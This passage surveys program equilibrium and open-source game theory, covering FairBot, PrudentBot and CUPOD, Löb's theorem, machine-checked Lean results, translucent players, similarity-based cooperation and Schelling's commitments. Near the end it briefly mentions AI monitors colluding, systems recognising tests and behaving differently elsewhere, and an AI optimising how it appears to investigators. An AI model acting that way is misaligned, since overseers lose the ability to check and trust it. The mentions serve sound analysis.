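4. If C has a proof, both programs find it and cooperate, so C is true.
5. So if Ψ has a proof, C is true. But that is exactly what Ψ states, so the reasoning up to here is a proof of Ψ.
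6. Ψ therefore has a proof, and C is true.

The system can carry out this whole argument, so the argument is a proof of C of the kind the programs search for. Only step 4 refers to the programs. For each FairBot, the proof is also a prediction of its own action, which is correct because the program acts on it.

Payor's lemma, a related result, does not need the self-referring sentence. It states that if the system proves □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*, then it proves *x*. In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, Critch (2023) explains that *x* can stand for "everyone in the group cooperates". The group's members cooperate on a slightly different condition from FairBot's, since they need only a proof that everyone will cooperate if that cooperation is provable. If *x* is true, then "□*x* → *x*" is trivially true, so a proof of *x* gives a proof of "□*x* → *x*", and by assumption everyone then cooperates.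 This argument itself proves "□*x* → *x*", so everyone does cooperate. According to *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, proofs of group cooperation that use the lemma are about a third as long or complex as those that use Löb's theorem.

### Soundness and the unconditional cooperator

A proof system is sound if everything it proves is true. If Peano arithmetic is sound, nobody can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only after proving that the opponent cooperates with it. An opponent could get 3 only by defecting while FairBot cooperates, which never happens, so the most it can get is the 2 from mutual cooperation. A pair of FairBots is therefore a program equilibrium, and unlike the copy-recognising program, FairBot doesn't require the two texts to match.

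FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, getting a payoff of 2 when it could have had 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a fault, arguing that many things in the world resemble unconditional cooperators and that people exploit them without hesitation. For example, a cold virus "cooperates" with its host by not mutating into something worse. The host could cooperate in return by going out and infecting friends, but nobody feels obliged to.

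Their alternative, PrudentBot, makes a second check:

    if there is a proof that the opponent cooperates with this program,
    and a proof that the opponent defects against an unconditional defector: cooperate
    otherwise: defect

An unconditional cooperator fails the second check, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets 3. FairBot and another PrudentBot both pass. To provably cooperate with FairBot but not with the unconditional cooperator, a program has to ask how its opponent treats a third party. Barasz and colleagues prove that if a program provably cooperates with FairBot and acts only on what it can prove about its opponent's behaviour towards it, then it also cooperates with the unconditional cooperator, because in both matches it can prove that its opponent cooperates.

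The second check requires a stronger proof system. FairBot defects against an unconditional defector because it finds no proof that the defector cooperates. To prove that FairBot defects, PrudentBot has to prove that no such proof exists. But an inconsistent system proves everything, including that the defector cooperates, so PrudentBot would have to prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. If it could, it would prove "□(0 = 1) → 0 = 1", and by Löb's theorem it would then prove 0 = 1. PrudentBot therefore makes its second check in PA+1, which is Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. If it used plain Peano arithmetic for both checks, it would not cooperate even with itself.

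Even with PA+1, PrudentBot defects against some programs that would return its cooperation. *Is there only one FairBot?* describes a program that cooperates if it can prove that there is a proof that its opponent cooperates. No opponent can exploit this program, and it cooperates with itself and would cooperate with PrudentBot if PrudentBot cooperated. But PrudentBot defects against it, because passing the second check would require PA+1 to prove its own consistency. Barasz and colleagues note that using a still stronger system for the second check would let PrudentBot cooperate with more programs without making it exploitable. However, no program does best against every opponent, since for any program there could be another that defects against it alone.

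### Proofs of limited length

FairBot as described can't be run in practice, because its search might never end. Critch limited the search to proofs of at most *k* characters. If none of them proves that its opponent will cooperate, FairBot defects. With a limit of 10 characters, it defects even against an unconditional cooperator, because no proof is that short.

Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for this setting. Here □ₖX(*k*) means that X(*k*) has a proof of at most *k* characters, where X(*k*) is a statement about programs with limit *k*. If the system proves, for all *k*, that □ₖX(*k*) → X(*k*), then it proves X(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold. Two FairBots with a large enough limit therefore cooperate. The proof fits within the limit because it is the same for every *k* except for the number *k* itself, which gets only three digits longer when the limit rises from a million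 characters to a billion.

Critch calls a program fair if it cooperates whenever there is a proof that its opponent cooperates, provided the proof fits within a length limit that allows for the length of the opponent's code. Any two fair programs, not just FairBots, cooperate once their limits are large enough, even if those limits differ. FairBot cooperates only if it can verify within its limit that its opponent cooperates. Critch and colleagues count this as an advantage because it rewards people for writing programs that others can understand. But it also means that FairBot defects against a program that would cooperate with it if that program's code is too complicated to analyse.

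Searching for the proof by going through all texts in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof, and Oesterheld proposed his grounded program partly to avoid this. Critch and colleagues reply that the order of the search doesn't affect the result. If both programs try the known proof of mutual cooperation first, they can finish in a fraction of a second. But somebody must work out that proof beforehand, and it has to fit the details of both programs.

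### When reading each other leads to defection

Löb's theorem has no preference for cooperation. Critch and colleagues consider FairBot's mirror image, which they call CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection":

    search for a proof that the opponent defects against this program
    if there is one: defect
    otherwise: cooperate

CUPOD cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, which makes it seem the kinder program. Because its proof system is sound, it never defects against a program that cooperates with it. But two CUPODs with a large limit on proof length defect against each other. The statement "both defect" would be true if it had a proof, so by Löb's theorem it has one. With a limit of 10 characters, neither could find a proof, so both would cooperate and get 2 each. The larger limit makes them better able to read each other but reduces their payoffs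 to 0.

Critch and colleagues argue that two organisations may be cooperating only because neither understands the other well enough to be sure the other will defect. If they then open their rules and records to each other, the expectation of defection can become self-fulfilling. They therefore recommend that an organisation change its default before revealing its inner workings, so that it cooperates when it finds good evidence of cooperation.

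Another of their programs, CIMCIC, cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. By Löb's theorem, two copies of CIMCIC also cooperate with each other, even though each is only looking for a proof that the other will cooperate if it does. The results also hold with some randomness. Suppose a program searches for a proof that the opponent cooperates with probability at least *q* and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability *q* itself. When the limits on the proof search are large, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2*q* − 1, which is 90% when *q* is 95%.

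They also listed ten open problems. One asked what happens when FairBot meets CUPOD, and another whether PrudentBot has a version with limited proofs.

### Machine-checked answers

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues settled the match between FairBot and CUPOD in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (November 2026). FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates, whatever the limit, so FairBot gets 3 and CUPOD gets −1. Critch and colleagues had conjectured this for large limits and had seen that a symmetry argument might prove it, since CUPOD is FairBot with the words "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged. But the exchange left the proof system unchanged, and the two actions might play different roles there.

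Duclaux and colleagues used a proof system consisting of Peano arithmetic with two extra symbols, one for each action, and an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. Exchanging the symbols throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. Exchanging the actions throughout a match between FairBot and CUPOD turns each program into the other. The match is therefore the same with the seats reversed, but every action has flipped, which is possible only if the two programs play opposite actions. Since FairBot can't be exploited, it must defect while CUPOD cooperates.

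All of this is in Lean, a language in which a small core program checks every step of a proof. Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code, working from definitions and theorem statements that the researchers supplied. About 96,000 of the lines prove that the proof system can verify its own proofs with a limited increase in length, which Critch had only argued was reasonable to expect. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, another Lean project from 2026, covers nine programs.

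The work also corrected an error. Critch and colleagues had stated that a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect" cooperates with an unconditional cooperator. Duclaux and colleagues prove that, for large limits, it defects against everybody. An "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so a proof that the program will defect would also prove the statement it is looking for, and make it defect. By Löb's theorem, it follows that such a proof exists, so the program defects whatever its opponent does.

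The researchers determined the outcomes of 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs. The other nine depend on how hard it is to prove that a search has failed. One of the twelve, DBot, simulates its opponent playing against an unconditional defector, then does the opposite of what the opponent did. FairBot defects against the defector, so DBot cooperates with FairBot. To cooperate in return, FairBot has to prove that DBot cooperates, which means proving within *k* characters that its own *k*-character search would fail against the defector.

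A program can't always prove, within its search limit, that its own search for a proof fails. One example is a program that cooperates if it can prove within the limit that it will defect, and otherwise defects. Its search fails, because if it found a proof, it would cooperate, and the proved statement would be false. If it could also prove within the same limit that the search fails, it would have a proof that it defects, and so it would cooperate.

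In each of the nine unresolved pairings, one of the programs can find the proof it needs only if the system can also prove, in about *k* characters, that it contains no contradiction of up to about *k* characters. The system can prove that it contains no such contradiction for any particular *k* by checking every case. Logicians know that the length of the shortest proof must be at least some fixed positive power of *k*, but not whether about *k* characters are enough. If the proof that FairBot needs about DBot fits within the limit, both programs cooperate and get 2 each. If it doesn't, FairBot defects and gets 3, so it earns more in this match when it fails to prove something true about itself.

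The same question affects PrudentBot. Duclaux and colleagues show that there is a version that searches only for proofs up to a limited length. But if both of its searches have the same limit, its cooperation with FairBot, or even with a copy of itself, depends on how long the required proofs are, which is unknown. Barasz and colleagues could run the second check in a stronger proof system, whereas a program with a length limit can only raise that limit.

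### Which programs survive

Duclaux and colleagues then asked which programs players would submit if they had to choose from a library of eight. The library contains FairBot, CUPOD, DBot, the two unconditional programs and three others that simulate their opponents:

- TitForTatBot does to its opponent what the opponent does to an unconditional cooperator.
- OBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with both unconditional programs.
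- EBot defects against programs that cooperate with an unconditional defector, and cooperates with most others.

The payoffs are those of the Prisoner's Dilemma above, and the researchers assumed that the long proofs of failure don't fit. The equilibria fall into three groups:

| Equilibria | Chance that both cooperate | Payoff to each player | Programs submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | 1 | 2 | FairBot, alone or mixed with the unconditional cooperator, TitForTatBot or both |
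| Partial cooperation | 11/18 | 1.5 | The unconditional cooperator (1/2), OBot (1/3) and EBot (1/6) |
| Full defection | 0 | 0 | The unconditional defector, alone or with OBot up to 1/3 of the time |

In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players submit FairBot with a probability of at least one ninth. At that minimum, they submit the unconditional cooperator two thirds of the time and TitForTatBot two ninths of the time. If they submitted the unconditional cooperator any more often, a player would do better by submitting the unconditional defector, which gets 3 against the unconditional cooperator and 0 against the other two programs.

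The researchers simulated 1,000 populations with random initial shares of the eight programs to see which equilibrium each would reach. A program's share grew whenever it earned more than the average. All 1,000 populations ended in full cooperation, and FairBot survived in every one. The unconditional cooperator and TitForTatBot survived alongside it in 955 of them. When the researchers added two hostile programs, one of which defects only against FairBot, 97.5% of the populations still reached full cooperation. With the original eight programs but the opposite assumption about the long proofs, 95.9% reached it.

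These results favour proof-based cooperation, but they depend on a small library and on FairBot being present from the start. The simulations also don't reduce an agent's payoff for the computation spent searching for proofs. Duclaux and colleagues worked out each outcome mathematically and used the results as the payoffs, because running the proof searches would take impractically long.

### Cooperation between different methods

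Programs written separately may differ in method as well as in source code, but Oesterheld showed that they can still cooperate. Suppose FairBot meets the grounded program. Let F stand for "FairBot cooperates" and G for "the grounded program cooperates". FairBot's code gives □G → F. The grounded program's code gives F → G, since it either cooperates outright or copies FairBot. Together these give □G → G, so G is provable by Löb's theorem, and both programs cooperate.

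CIMCIC also cooperates with both of them. PrudentBot needs a small change, because the grounded program cooperates outright with probability ε, even with an unconditional defector, and so fails PrudentBot's second check. Oesterheld's version requires only a proof that the opponent defects against the defector with probability at least θ, where θ is no greater than 1 − ε. With that change, and with ε at most 2/3, any two of the four programs form an equilibrium in which both cooperate. The copy-recognising program defects against all four.

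These proofs ignore the limit on proof length. Duclaux and colleagues' findings about PrudentBot suggest that it is the agent most likely to drop out of the group when the limit applies.

### Agents that proofs cannot reach

Barasz and colleagues say their results do not yet imply that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. They note that the results assume a perfectly reliable exchange of source code and may require enormous computations, and they claim to have shown only that such cooperation is possible. *Math for AI safety* (2026) likewise treats the FairBot result as a proof of concept.

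Critch and colleagues are more hopeful that the reasoning can be generalised. The agents must be able to represent numbers and computations, derive beliefs from other beliefs, and reason about those derivations and how much effort they take. A capable general reasoner would have all three abilities, whether or not it worked by formal proof. Critch and colleagues even draft a written prediction that two organisations will cooperate, which both could sign after inspecting each other. It comes true if each has a firm policy of cooperating once it is convinced that the other will. It isn't a contract and adds no enforcement.

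Besides a capable reader, the derivation requires two facts about the programs' code, □B → A and □A → B. FairBot's rule is a few lines long, so these facts are easy to prove. An organisation's rules may be clear enough for a persuasive informal version of the argument. But a language model's behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights, and nobody knows how to prove from them that the model follows such a rule. If two models each required a proof before cooperating, they would both defect, even if both were willing to cooperate.

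The obvious remedy is for agents to rely on probable beliefs about each other instead of proofs. The randomised programs above don't do this. Although their actions are uncertain, each program still has the other's exact code and a rigorous proof about it. Some researchers hope that Payor's lemma will extend to agents with uncertain beliefs where Löb's theorem does not. As of May 2026, the wiki entry *Payor's Lemma* still treated this as unsettled. Duclaux and colleagues look instead to mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, which might find features of a model that other agents could rely on.

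Ondras's *Lean-Verified Handshake* instead leaves the agents opaque. Each agent acts through a small wrapper program, verified in Lean, and whatever it declares to the wrapper is binding. The other agents need to understand only the wrapper. They learn what an agent has committed to do, but nothing about the decision procedure behind that commitment.

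## Cooperation when agents can be read only in part

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier called people translucent, because others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing, but not with certainty. As MacIntosh explains in *Two Gauthiers?*, Gauthier argued that it is rational to acquire a disposition to behave morally towards people who share it, because no other attainable disposition brings greater benefits from dealing with them. Gauthier called someone with this disposition a constrained maximiser, and someone who defects whenever that benefits them more a straightforward maximiser.

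A constrained maximiser resembles FairBot but relies on fallible impressions instead of proofs. Two constrained maximisers may fail to recognise each other and defect, or one may mistake a straightforward maximiser for a constrained one and get −1. Suppose half the population is constrained, constrained maximisers recognise each other 80% of the time, and straightforward ones fool them 20% of the time. Constrained maximisers then average 0.5 × 0.8 × 2 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.7, and straightforward ones average 0.5 × 0.2 × 3 = 0.3. If the two rates are 60% and 40%, the averages are 0.4 and 0.6, so straightforward maximisers do better.

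In general, if a share *r* of the population is constrained, constraint is advantageous when the rate of recognition is more than 1 + 1/(2*r*) times the rate of being fooled. This threshold is 2 when half the population is constrained and 6 when only a tenth is, so constrained agents have to be better at reading others when they are rarer.

### Decisions that may leak

Gauthier considered lasting dispositions. Halpern and Pass (2018), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, consider a single decision that may leak before the other player acts. In their example, two firms must each decide whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small gain, and being sued costs much more, so the firms face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each firm must discuss the decision with its board, and someone may leak it in time for the other firm to change its plans.

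With the payoffs used here, a player who cooperates with a cooperator gets 2. Suppose that if this player switched to defection, the other would find out with probability *q* and defect too. The player who switched would then get 0 with probability *q* and 3 otherwise, an average of 3(1 − *q*). This is no more than 2 when *q* is at least 1/3. So a one-in-three chance of discovery is enough to make cooperating at least as good as defecting, provided the other player would otherwise cooperate. Halpern and Pass remark that two countries might even benefit from spying on each other.

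Each player in this argument needs only a belief, possibly false, about how the other would react to its switching, whereas players in a program game must know each other's plans. Translucency does not guarantee cooperation. Halpern and Pass show that when players may hold any beliefs about how others would react, common belief in one another's rationality rules out very little. It excludes a strategy only if the best possible result of that strategy is worse than the worst possible result of another, and the test is then repeated on the strategies that remain. Cooperation can bring 2 and defection can bring 0, so cooperation survives, but defection does too.

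### Why people might feel transparent

Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, use this model to explain why many people cooperate in laboratory games with strangers they will never meet again. They consider a player who intends to cooperate, expects the other to cooperate with probability β, and thinks the other would notice a change of mind with probability α. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the player's expected payoff is 3β − 1 from cooperating and 3β(1 − α) from defecting, because the other player won't cooperate if they notice the change. Cooperation is better when αβ exceeds 1/3. A player who gives the other a 50% chance of cooperating therefore needs α to be above 2/3, and one who puts that chance below 1/3 should defect whatever the value of α.

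More generally, if cooperating costs *c* and gives the other player *b*, the condition is αβ*b* > *c*. This fits the finding that people cooperate more when the benefit is larger or the cost is smaller. The model also accounts for opposite effects of group size in two other games. In a public goods game, players decide how much of a dollar to put into a common pool. If each dollar contributed returns 50 cents to every player, someone with α and β both equal to one half should contribute in groups of six or more, because a larger group contains more people who might notice and respond. In price competition, a firm that keeps its price high sells nothing if one rival undercuts it, so cooperation is riskier when there are more firms, and experimenters find less of it.

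The model could also explain an odd result from the psychologists Shafir and Tversky. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, 63% of people defected when they did not know the other player's choice, and 90% did when they knew it. Once the other player has chosen, they can no longer react to a change of mind, so translucency gives no reason to cooperate.

Participants in these experiments sit at separate computers and cannot see each other, so the true value of α is zero. Capraro and Halpern answer this objection by saying that people bring beliefs from everyday life, where faces, gossip and slips of the tongue do reveal plans. Psychologists have found that people overestimate how easily others can read their feelings and detect their lies. If Capraro and Halpern are right, two people who wrongly believe they are transparent can get 2 each, while two who knew the truth would get 0.

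This explanation isn't the only one that fits the evidence. A model by Charness and Rabin, in which people care about total welfare and about whoever is worst off, predicts all the same regularities in these games. Capraro and Halpern think several causes are probably at work, and note that nobody has yet measured α directly.

### Knowing only how alike two agents are

Translucent players may learn what another player is about to do. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, show that agents can cooperate with less information. In their model, each player submits a policy. Before acting, each policy receives a noisy measure of how different the two policies are, given as a single number, and learns nothing else about its opponent. A trusted mediator might supply this number, or the agents might see that they come from the same code base.

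The simplest policies cooperate if the number is at or below some threshold and defect otherwise. Suppose the difference between two such policies is the gap between their thresholds, and each policy receives this gap plus its own random noise, spread evenly between 0 and 1. If both thresholds are 1, the gap is zero, the number never exceeds 1, and both always cooperate. The following table shows what happens if player 1 lowers the threshold while player 2 keeps it at 1:

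| Player 1's threshold | Player 1 cooperates | Player 2 cooperates | Player 1's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 90% | 1.9 |
| 0.75 | 50% | 75% | 1.75 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

A lower threshold makes player 1 defect more often, but it also widens the gap, so player 2 defects more often too. As the threshold falls from 1 to 0.5, player 1's rate of cooperation falls twice as fast as player 2's. Player 1 saves 0.01 for each percentage point of cooperation it withholds but loses 0.03 for each point player 2 withholds, so it loses overall. Raising the threshold above 1 doesn't help, because it widens the gap without saving anything. It is therefore an equilibrium for both players to use a threshold of 1. With this kind of noise, the equilibrium requires cooperation to be worth at least twice as much to the receiver as the giver gives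 up.

Any other shared threshold between 0 and 1 is also an equilibrium, but the players cooperate less. If both thresholds are 0 or lower, the players always defect, which is an equilibrium too.

The copy-recognising program is an extreme case of this approach, in which the measure distinguishes only "identical" from "different". Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues prove that, with the right measure, similarity can support the same outcomes as full transparency, including lopsided ones. But the lopsided outcomes require an odd measure, under which a policy can count as different from its own copy.

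In games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on gives both players the same payoff if the similarity measure meets three conditions. The measure must treat the players alike, no policy can look more similar than a copy does, and a player must be able to make its policy look as different as possible whatever action it wants to take. If one player received less, that player could do better by submitting a copy of the other's policy. Information about similarity can thus narrow down the many equilibria that full transparency allows.

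### Learning to cooperate with similar agents

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues also tested whether neural networks could learn such policies. They built a harder Prisoner's Dilemma in which a network cooperates to the extent that it reproduces one complicated mathematical function, and defects to the extent that it reproduces another. Mutual cooperation gave each network a payoff of −1, and mutual defection gave each −5. The networks took turns improving their policies, each against the other's current policy.

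Starting from random policies, the networks generally ended in mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26 over 26 runs. A policy that cooperates only with similar policies is the best reply to another such policy, but the best reply to a policy that ignores similarity is to defect. Neither network therefore benefits from being the first to cooperate based on similarity.

The researchers then pretrained each network to do well against a copy of itself and against randomly generated opponents. This taught the networks to cooperate when the difference was small and defect when it was large. In 26 of 28 runs, further training against each other led to a partly cooperative equilibrium. The average payoff over all 28 runs was −2.77, and the two networks' payoffs typically differed by about 0.04.

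Most of the cooperation came from the pretraining. The networks cooperated almost fully when it ended, then cooperated less as they trained against each other. They had also only practised telling copies from random networks, which may not prepare a network for a skilled opponent that defects despite being similar in most respects.

### Beliefs about the other program

A similarity score is one of many possible clues to an opponent's procedure. Duclaux and colleagues, whose machine-checked results about proof-based programs assumed full transparency, also developed a general way to describe partial transparency. Each program receives a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. The belief assigns a probability to each program in a known library. A transparency map specifies, for each program, which belief its opponent will receive about it. At one extreme, the belief assigns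 probability 1 to the true program, as in an ordinary program game. At the other, the opponent learns nothing because every program produces the same belief.

Programs then need a rule for acting on uncertain beliefs. Duclaux and colleagues give each program a caution level between 0 and 1. A program first works out what it would do against each possible opponent if it were sure of facing that one. It then adds up the probabilities of the opponents it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total is at least its caution level.

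This makes FairBot exploitable. Suppose its caution level is 0.8 and it assigns probability 0.85 to facing a copy of itself and 0.15 to facing an unconditional defector. It will cooperate, and if the opponent is the defector, FairBot gets −1. This can happen even though its proofs are correct, because they may be about a different program from the one it is facing.

### Changes that the other player cannot see

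Learning a lot about another agent does not help if none of the information bears on what the agent will do. Duclaux and colleagues make this precise. A player has undetectable deviations if, whatever program the player submits and whatever belief it receives, for each possible action there is a program that takes that action and looks exactly the same to the opponent. The researchers prove the following theorem:

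If both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of program equilibria without randomising are exactly the Nash equilibria without randomising of the original game.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this leaves mutual defection as the only equilibrium outcome. Suppose that Alice's program cooperates in some equilibrium. She could replace it with a lookalike that defects. Bob's program would receive the same belief and act as before, while Alice would gain 1, so the original pair of programs was not an equilibrium.

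One unreadable player is enough to prevent cooperation in this game, even if that player can read the other perfectly. If only Alice has undetectable deviations, then by the same argument her program must defect in any such equilibrium. Bob's program must then defect too, because otherwise he would get −1 and could do better with a program that always defects.

Duclaux and colleagues point out that tests an agent can recognise, which were already a problem with Bobble's system, are an example of this. If Bob knows only how Alice's program behaves on a set of test inputs, she can submit a different program that behaves the same way on those inputs and differently on all others.

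### How much transparency is enough

The researchers varied transparency between no information and full information in steps of 0.01. They used the same eight programs as before and measured transparency as the fraction of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs requires three bits, so a transparency of 0.48 corresponds to about 1.44 bits.

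Two kinds of signal were compared. Under the behavioural signal, a program is more likely to be confused with others that act as it does against most opponents, and under the textual signal, with others whose code has a similar structure.

With the behavioural signal and a caution level of 0.8, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and every simulated population reaches it. The change is abrupt because the programs follow cut-off rules. A slightly better signal has no effect until it pushes some program's belief past the caution level, when that program changes its action.

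More cautious programs need more transparency:

| Caution level | Transparency needed, behavioural signal | Transparency needed, textual signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At a caution level of 1, programs must be certain before they cooperate. Without full transparency, these signals leave some probability on every program in the library, including the unconditional defector, so certainty is impossible. Caution protects a program from exploitation, but too much prevents cooperation even between two willing programs.

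Mutual defection is an equilibrium at every level of transparency, but no simulated population ended there once full cooperation was possible. Below the thresholds, nearly all populations settled on defection. In a few narrow ranges of the behavioural signal, such as 0.13 to 0.15 at a caution level of 0.8, populations instead cycled among partly cooperative mixtures.

The exact thresholds depend on the library, and the single jump depends on the assumption that long proofs of failed searches don't fit within the programs' limits. If they do fit, cooperation still appears at high transparency, but at the higher caution levels it also appears at some low levels of transparency and disappears in between.

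More transparency is not always desirable, because cooperation between agents may harm third parties. For example, AI systems that are supposed to check each other's work may collude instead.

### Strategies written in plain language

Most descriptions of how an agent decides are written in ordinary language and need interpretation, unlike code or probabilities over a fixed library. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass 2026) studies agents that can read such descriptions. One player, the dictator, starts with 60 and either splits it equally with the recipient or keeps it all. The recipient has no move. Each player's strategy is a short public document, and the dictator's decision may depend on the recipient's document. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both documents and works out what the dictator's strategy requires.

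Glass had each of nine strategies play every other strategy and a copy of itself, in both roles. A player who receives an amount *v* scores ln(1 + *v*), so extra money adds less to the score the more the player has. The two matches between a pair of strategies together form a Prisoner's Dilemma. If both strategies share in both roles, each scores 6.87 in total, and if both take, each scores 4.11. If one takes and the other shares, the taker scores 7.55 and the sharer scores 3.43.

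| Rank | Strategy | Rule for the dictator | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mirror | Share if the recipient would share with this strategy | 59.06 |
| 2 | Cooperation coalition | Share with cooperative strategies, but take from selfish ones and from those that are generous to selfish ones | 59.01 |
| 3 | Chivalry | Treat the recipient as it would treat someone who always shares | 57.65 |
| 4 | Conditional cooperator | Share with strategies that share with reciprocators and refuse non-reciprocators | 56.30 |
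| 5= | Anti-exploiter | Share with strategies that seem kind or cooperative | 55.62 |
| 5= | Universalizability | Share if copies of the recipient would share with one another | 55.62 |
| 7 | Intelligence | Share with strategies whose decisions depend on the recipient in a non-trivial way | 52.86 |
| 8 | Generous | Always share | 48.08 |
| 9 | Selfish | Always take | 40.43 |

The two unconditional strategies, Selfish and Generous, came last. Selfish received a share only from Generous, and four of the nine strategies, including Selfish, took from Generous. Generous's document was as clear as possible, but it also showed that taking from Generous would have no consequences.

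Well-meaning strategies also came into conflict. The coalition takes from Generous because Generous rewards selfish strategies. Chivalry treats the coalition as the coalition treats Generous, so the two take from each other. Glass also simulated populations in which successful strategies spread. With strong selection, nearly everybody ended up sharing, in one of two kinds of population. About 80% of random starting mixtures led to a population of Mirror, the coalition and the conditional cooperator, in which Generous almost died out. The other 20% led to one in which Chivalry protected Generous.

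### Why it matters more to be read correctly than to read others correctly

Sharing lowers the dictator's score by 0.68, from ln 61 to ln 31, and gives the recipient ln 31, or 3.43, about 5.07 times as much. A strategy therefore loses 0.68 if it misreads a recipient and shares when it should have taken, but 3.43 if another dictator misreads it and takes when it should have shared. Glass calls a strategy legible if readers classify it as its behaviour warrants. At these payoffs, a strategy's author should care much more about making it legible than about making it judge others exactly.

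The gap between first and second place illustrates this exchange rate. The coalition shared with five fewer strategies than Mirror did, which raised its score by 3.38. But Chivalry shared with Mirror and took from the coalition, which lowered the coalition's score by 3.43 and left it 0.05 behind Mirror.

The factor of five comes from how Glass set up the payoffs. If scores were proportional to money, the dictator would lose 30 by sharing and the recipient would gain 30, so both kinds of error would lose the same amount.

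Glass had two other models repeat all 81 decisions to check whether the results depended on which model was the reader. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the original on 79 of them and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 78. The disagreements were over five borderline cases, such as whether Intelligence counts as a reciprocator. Every original decision matched the majority of the three models.

Readers can agree on a case even when the documents don't settle it. When Mirror meets Mirror, each shares if the other would share, so the text fits equally well whether both share or both take. FairBot's code leads to cooperation in the same situation because of Löb's theorem, but nothing comparable applies to an English sentence. The model chose to share. In a related match it reasoned that Mirror resembles tit for tat and is cooperative in nature, and Glass defends this reading as what the document's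 writer probably intended. A less charitable reader could have chosen to take without contradicting the document, so some of the cooperation came from the reader and not from the strategies.

Glass's game also guarantees that players follow their documents, because the model carries out the published text. Nobody can publish Mirror and then act like Selfish. If players made their own decisions after publishing, that switch would be undetectable. Outside the game, as Glass points out, a reader would have to investigate how an AI system behaves, and the system might be optimising how it appears in those investigations.

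## Commitments and the power to revise them

Glass's players had to act on the documents they published, and players in a program game can't swap programs once the programs start reading one another. Most agents can change their minds, and anyone who has read their plans knows it. A commitment removes that freedom, and the agent can benefit considerably from losing it.

### How giving up options can pay

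Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), describes a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and hopes to get it for $16,000. Refusing to go higher is useless if the seller knows that the buyer would rather pay $19,000 than lose the house. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can either take $16,000 or lose the sale.

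The bet has to be irrevocable. Otherwise, Schelling notes, the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to cancel it, and the bargaining would start again. The seller also has to know about the bet. A seller who doesn't will hold out for $19,000, and the buyer, who can no longer afford that, will lose the house.

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can yield or go straight:

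| | Other yields | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Go straight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can only go straight. The other driver then does best to yield, getting 1 instead of 0, and the first driver gets 4. If the first driver has a spare wheel and the other knows it, throwing one out achieves nothing.

Committing is riskier when neither driver can see what the other has done. Schelling's example is bargaining by letter, where an offer binds the sender once it is signed, but the other party learns of it only when it arrives. Suppose a driver thinks there is a probability *p* that the other has already committed to going straight, and that otherwise the other will see the driver's commitment and yield. Committing is then worth 4(1 − *p*). A driver who waits gets 1 if the other has committed and, assuming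 both yield, 3 if not. Waiting is therefore worth *p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 − 2*p*, so committing is better only if *p* is below 1/2. If two uncommitted drivers would sometimes crash and average only 2, the threshold rises to 2/3.

If each driver has to decide without seeing the other's choice, choosing between committing and waiting has the same payoffs as Chicken itself. In the equilibrium where they behave alike, each commits half the time. They crash one time in four and average 2, whereas two drivers who yielded would each get 3. Schelling points out that being unable to receive messages can help in such a situation, because nobody can deter an agent who is known to be out of reach, so the other side has to hold back.

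### Committing to probabilities

An agent can also commit to a procedure that leaves its action to chance. The following game appeared earlier as a case where the ability to simulate the column player hurts the row player:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without commitment, the players choose Down and Left, and the column player gets 1. If the column player commits to Right, the row player answers with Up, and the column player gets 2. The column player can do even better by committing to play Left slightly less than a third of the time and Right otherwise. Up is still the row player's best reply, and the column player averages almost 2.33.

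For this to work, the row player has to know the column player's decision procedure, meaning the probabilities, but not the result of the draw. A row player who saw the result would play Down in response to Left, and the column player's average would fall to about 1.67, less than it would get by simply committing to Right.

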